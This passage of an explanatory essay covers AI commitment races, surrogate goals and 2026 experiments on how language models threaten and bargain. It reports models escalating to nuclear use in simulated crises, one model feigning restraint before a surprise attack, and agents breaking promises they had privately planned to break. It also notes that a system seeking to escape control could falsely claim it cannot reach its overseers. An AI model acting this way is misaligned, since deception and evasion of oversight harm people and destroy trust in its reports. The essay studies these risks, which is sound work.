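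Simply making conflict less destructive is risky. Suppose a clash in the 60% example leaves each AI with 20 instead of nothing. Committing is now safer, so each AI commits a third of the time and they clash 11% of the time. Each gets 46.7 on average, which is less than the original 48. If the AIs had still committed only 20% of the time, each would have averaged 48.8. A safe Pareto improvement therefore has to include a promise to bargain as if conflict were still as destructive as before.

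### How early commitments could rule this out

The need for that promise is why the order of decisions matters. If Bob protects himself first and sets his demands afterwards, he may tell his agent never to give in, since refusing can no longer hurt him. Alice would foresee this and ignore the surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that an agent should adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment, so that whoever sets the demands still has something to lose. An AI that has already locked in a demand may be too late to adopt one.

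An unconditional commitment can also rule out a safer one. In another of the centre's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence over those values, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could add a clause saying that if the talks fail, they will fight without the device. The clause would leave their demands unchanged and apply only if both AIs had added it. An AI that had already bound itself to use the device in every case could not add the clause.

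Developers could cause the same problem with a sensible rule. Suppose a company forbids its AI to change its own goals without human approval. If a war between AI systems has killed everyone who could approve, the AI can no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The centre proposes an exception for surrogate goals when consultation is impossible, and thinks the added risk would be minimal. That seems optimistic, because a system that wanted to escape control would have a reason to conclude that it could not reach anyone. Developers might reasonably prefer a rule without exceptions.

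Even if an improvement is available, the parties may refuse it. One may fear that its willingness to take part will encourage the other to demand more, or the two may quarrel over which improvement to adopt. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) studies programs that renegotiate when they would otherwise fail to coordinate. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper identifies conditions under which each agent would choose such an improvement for its own benefit, and under which no agent would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything. The result assumes that the agents commit independently and hold certain beliefs about rivals who refuse to take part. It also assumes that they can verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances, which is far more than any government could verify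 about another.

### Better promises, or only firmer ones

If AI systems could meet part of that standard, some of their commitments would be safer than governments' commitments. A government that wants to cooperate only with cooperative partners has to guess what they will do. An AI could publish a rule that it cooperates if and only if its partner is bound by the same rule. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each side normally does better by betraying the other, two such agents would both cooperate, and neither could gain by secretly changing its rule.

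An AI could also make the assurances that Schelling thought every threat needed. If a rival could inspect its instructions, the AI might prove both that it would fight if attacked and that it would not attack first. The instructions could also specify a limited response, so the rival would not have to guess how an angry public would react to dead soldiers.

Reading an AI's instructions does not prove that it will follow them. Most of the hopeful cases also assume that the agents take the time to write careful, conditional commitments, but the warning is that they may not. Kokotajlo argues that an AI could make a devastating commitment merely by changing its code, whereas people can rarely bind themselves so completely. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against than people and less worried about their reputations. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her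 breath until her parents gave her candy, but who fortunately could not bind herself to do it.

Even a purely defensive commitment becomes dangerous if nobody can pause it. Suppose a system has a 1% chance each year of receiving a false report of an attack. If it must always respond, the chance of an unnecessary war over thirty years is about 26%. If it can stop to check, and catches nine out of ten false reports, the chance falls to about 3%. Khrushchev was able to contact Kennedy before acting on the false report about the Berlin Wall. An AI built to make its response certain might have no such step, because an adversary could try to exploit the delay.

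### Would capable systems avoid the trap?

Kokotajlo argues that a highly capable AI could make the mistake in the 60% example, even though anyone who can follow the example can see the danger. The AI would be under pressure to commit before it had finished thinking. It would weigh the value of learning more against the value of influencing others early, and might commit while it still misunderstood something important. Even if it were wiser than people in general, it might not be wise about this in time.

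The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts more of the objection. It expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely. It worries that earlier and less careful systems, or the people in charge of them, will have made commitments that their successors cannot undo. It adds that AIs that are skilled at other tasks may not be skilled at reasoning about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining, and reports that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements even when given plenty of background material.

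This is a better reply than Kokotajlo's because it does not require a very capable system to make a basic mistake. It does require an early system that can make commitments its successors cannot escape but still reasons badly enough to make foolish ones. AI systems may not fit that description for long. Developers can usually retrain or switch off an early system, and a rival that knows this has little reason to believe the system's commitments. The reply is strongest for commitments that people deliberately make durable, for example by giving an AI control of weapons with instructions that nobody can override.

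People also make fewer serious threats than the argument about bullies and cowards might lead one to expect. Kokotajlo answers that people do get into costly fights, especially where no authority can stop them, and that AI systems should do better. Another suggestion is that any AI foolish enough to join a commitment race would be too foolish to be dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not rely on it.

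### Language models in simulated crises

Several experiments published in 2026 tested how language models threaten, promise and bargain. In the four described here, no model could irrevocably bind itself in front of another, so the results are only indirect evidence about commitment races.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, 21 in all. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced an intention. Each then chose an action without seeing the other's choice, and the action did not have to match the announcement.

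The models escalated readily. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Payne could observe the opponent's next move after 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts and threats to actual use. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

These results are alarming, but the 25% figure doesn't estimate how often nuclear threats deter, because the count begins after a crisis has started and so misses any attack that a player never considered. The game also rewarded winning, and some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again. The threats also did not bind the players who made them. Claude's actions usually matched its announcements when the stakes were low, but 70% of the time at the middle levels of escalation, it went further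 than it had announced.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. Against the other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of the games with a deadline, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then ordered a large nuclear campaign on the nineteenth. The simulation sometimes represented accidents by replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one, and here it turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war. Only the player that suffered an accident knew it was accidental. This supports the worry about fixed responses, since an opponent bound to retaliate would have done so for an all-out attack that nobody had ordered.

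Payne also suggests that credible threats can speed up a war instead of preventing one. Two copies of Claude, which opponents had tended to find credible, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and their game ended by the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2, with a similar reputation, played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pairing played only one game, and the scenarios were not the same, so the difference could easily be due to something other than credibility.

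Independent evidence indicates that a single run is a poor guide to a model's tendencies. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) varied the country and wording in 151 expert-written scenarios to produce 9,514 prompts, then gave each of eight models every prompt five times. In scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the prompts. The share of answers in these scenarios that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

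These rates are much lower than the near-universal nuclear use in Payne's games, but the two measure different things, because a model answering one question has no opponent to escalate against and no earlier threats to carry out. Even a 5% chance of nuclear use on each turn would lead to at least one use in 64% of 20-turn games.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether models keep promises that nothing forces them to keep. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent made a private plan, announced what it would do, and then acted. GPT-5.2 broke its word between 15.3% and 96.7% of the time depending on the game, Claude Opus 4.6 between 0% and 61.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick between 10.2% and 98.6%. Where broken promises were most common, in more than 90% of cases the agent had already stated in its private plan that it intended to break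 the promise.

The worst results came from mixing models. In one game the players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal at the others' expense. Llama tended to treat the others' announcements as binding and ordered the cheap meal when the others said they would. The other models treated announcements as non-binding. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A commitment can deter only if the other side recognises it as one, and these models did not interpret announcements the same way.

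Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals using 101 scenarios like the one about Alice and Bob. They wanted a model to give in to a threat to burn money exactly as often as it gave in to the equivalent harmful threat. Simply instructing the model to do this worked poorly. Further training on examples worked much better, as did splitting the task into three separate steps, in which the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary threat, and answered the translation without seeing the original. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

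The experiment used old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which needed much help to bargain sensibly. In early trials, some never gave in to any threat, while even strong models often gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend money baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers had to write prompts to correct both problems before testing anything else. No model played the threatener, so the experiment could not show whether an adversary would believe in a surrogate goal and choose to burn its money.
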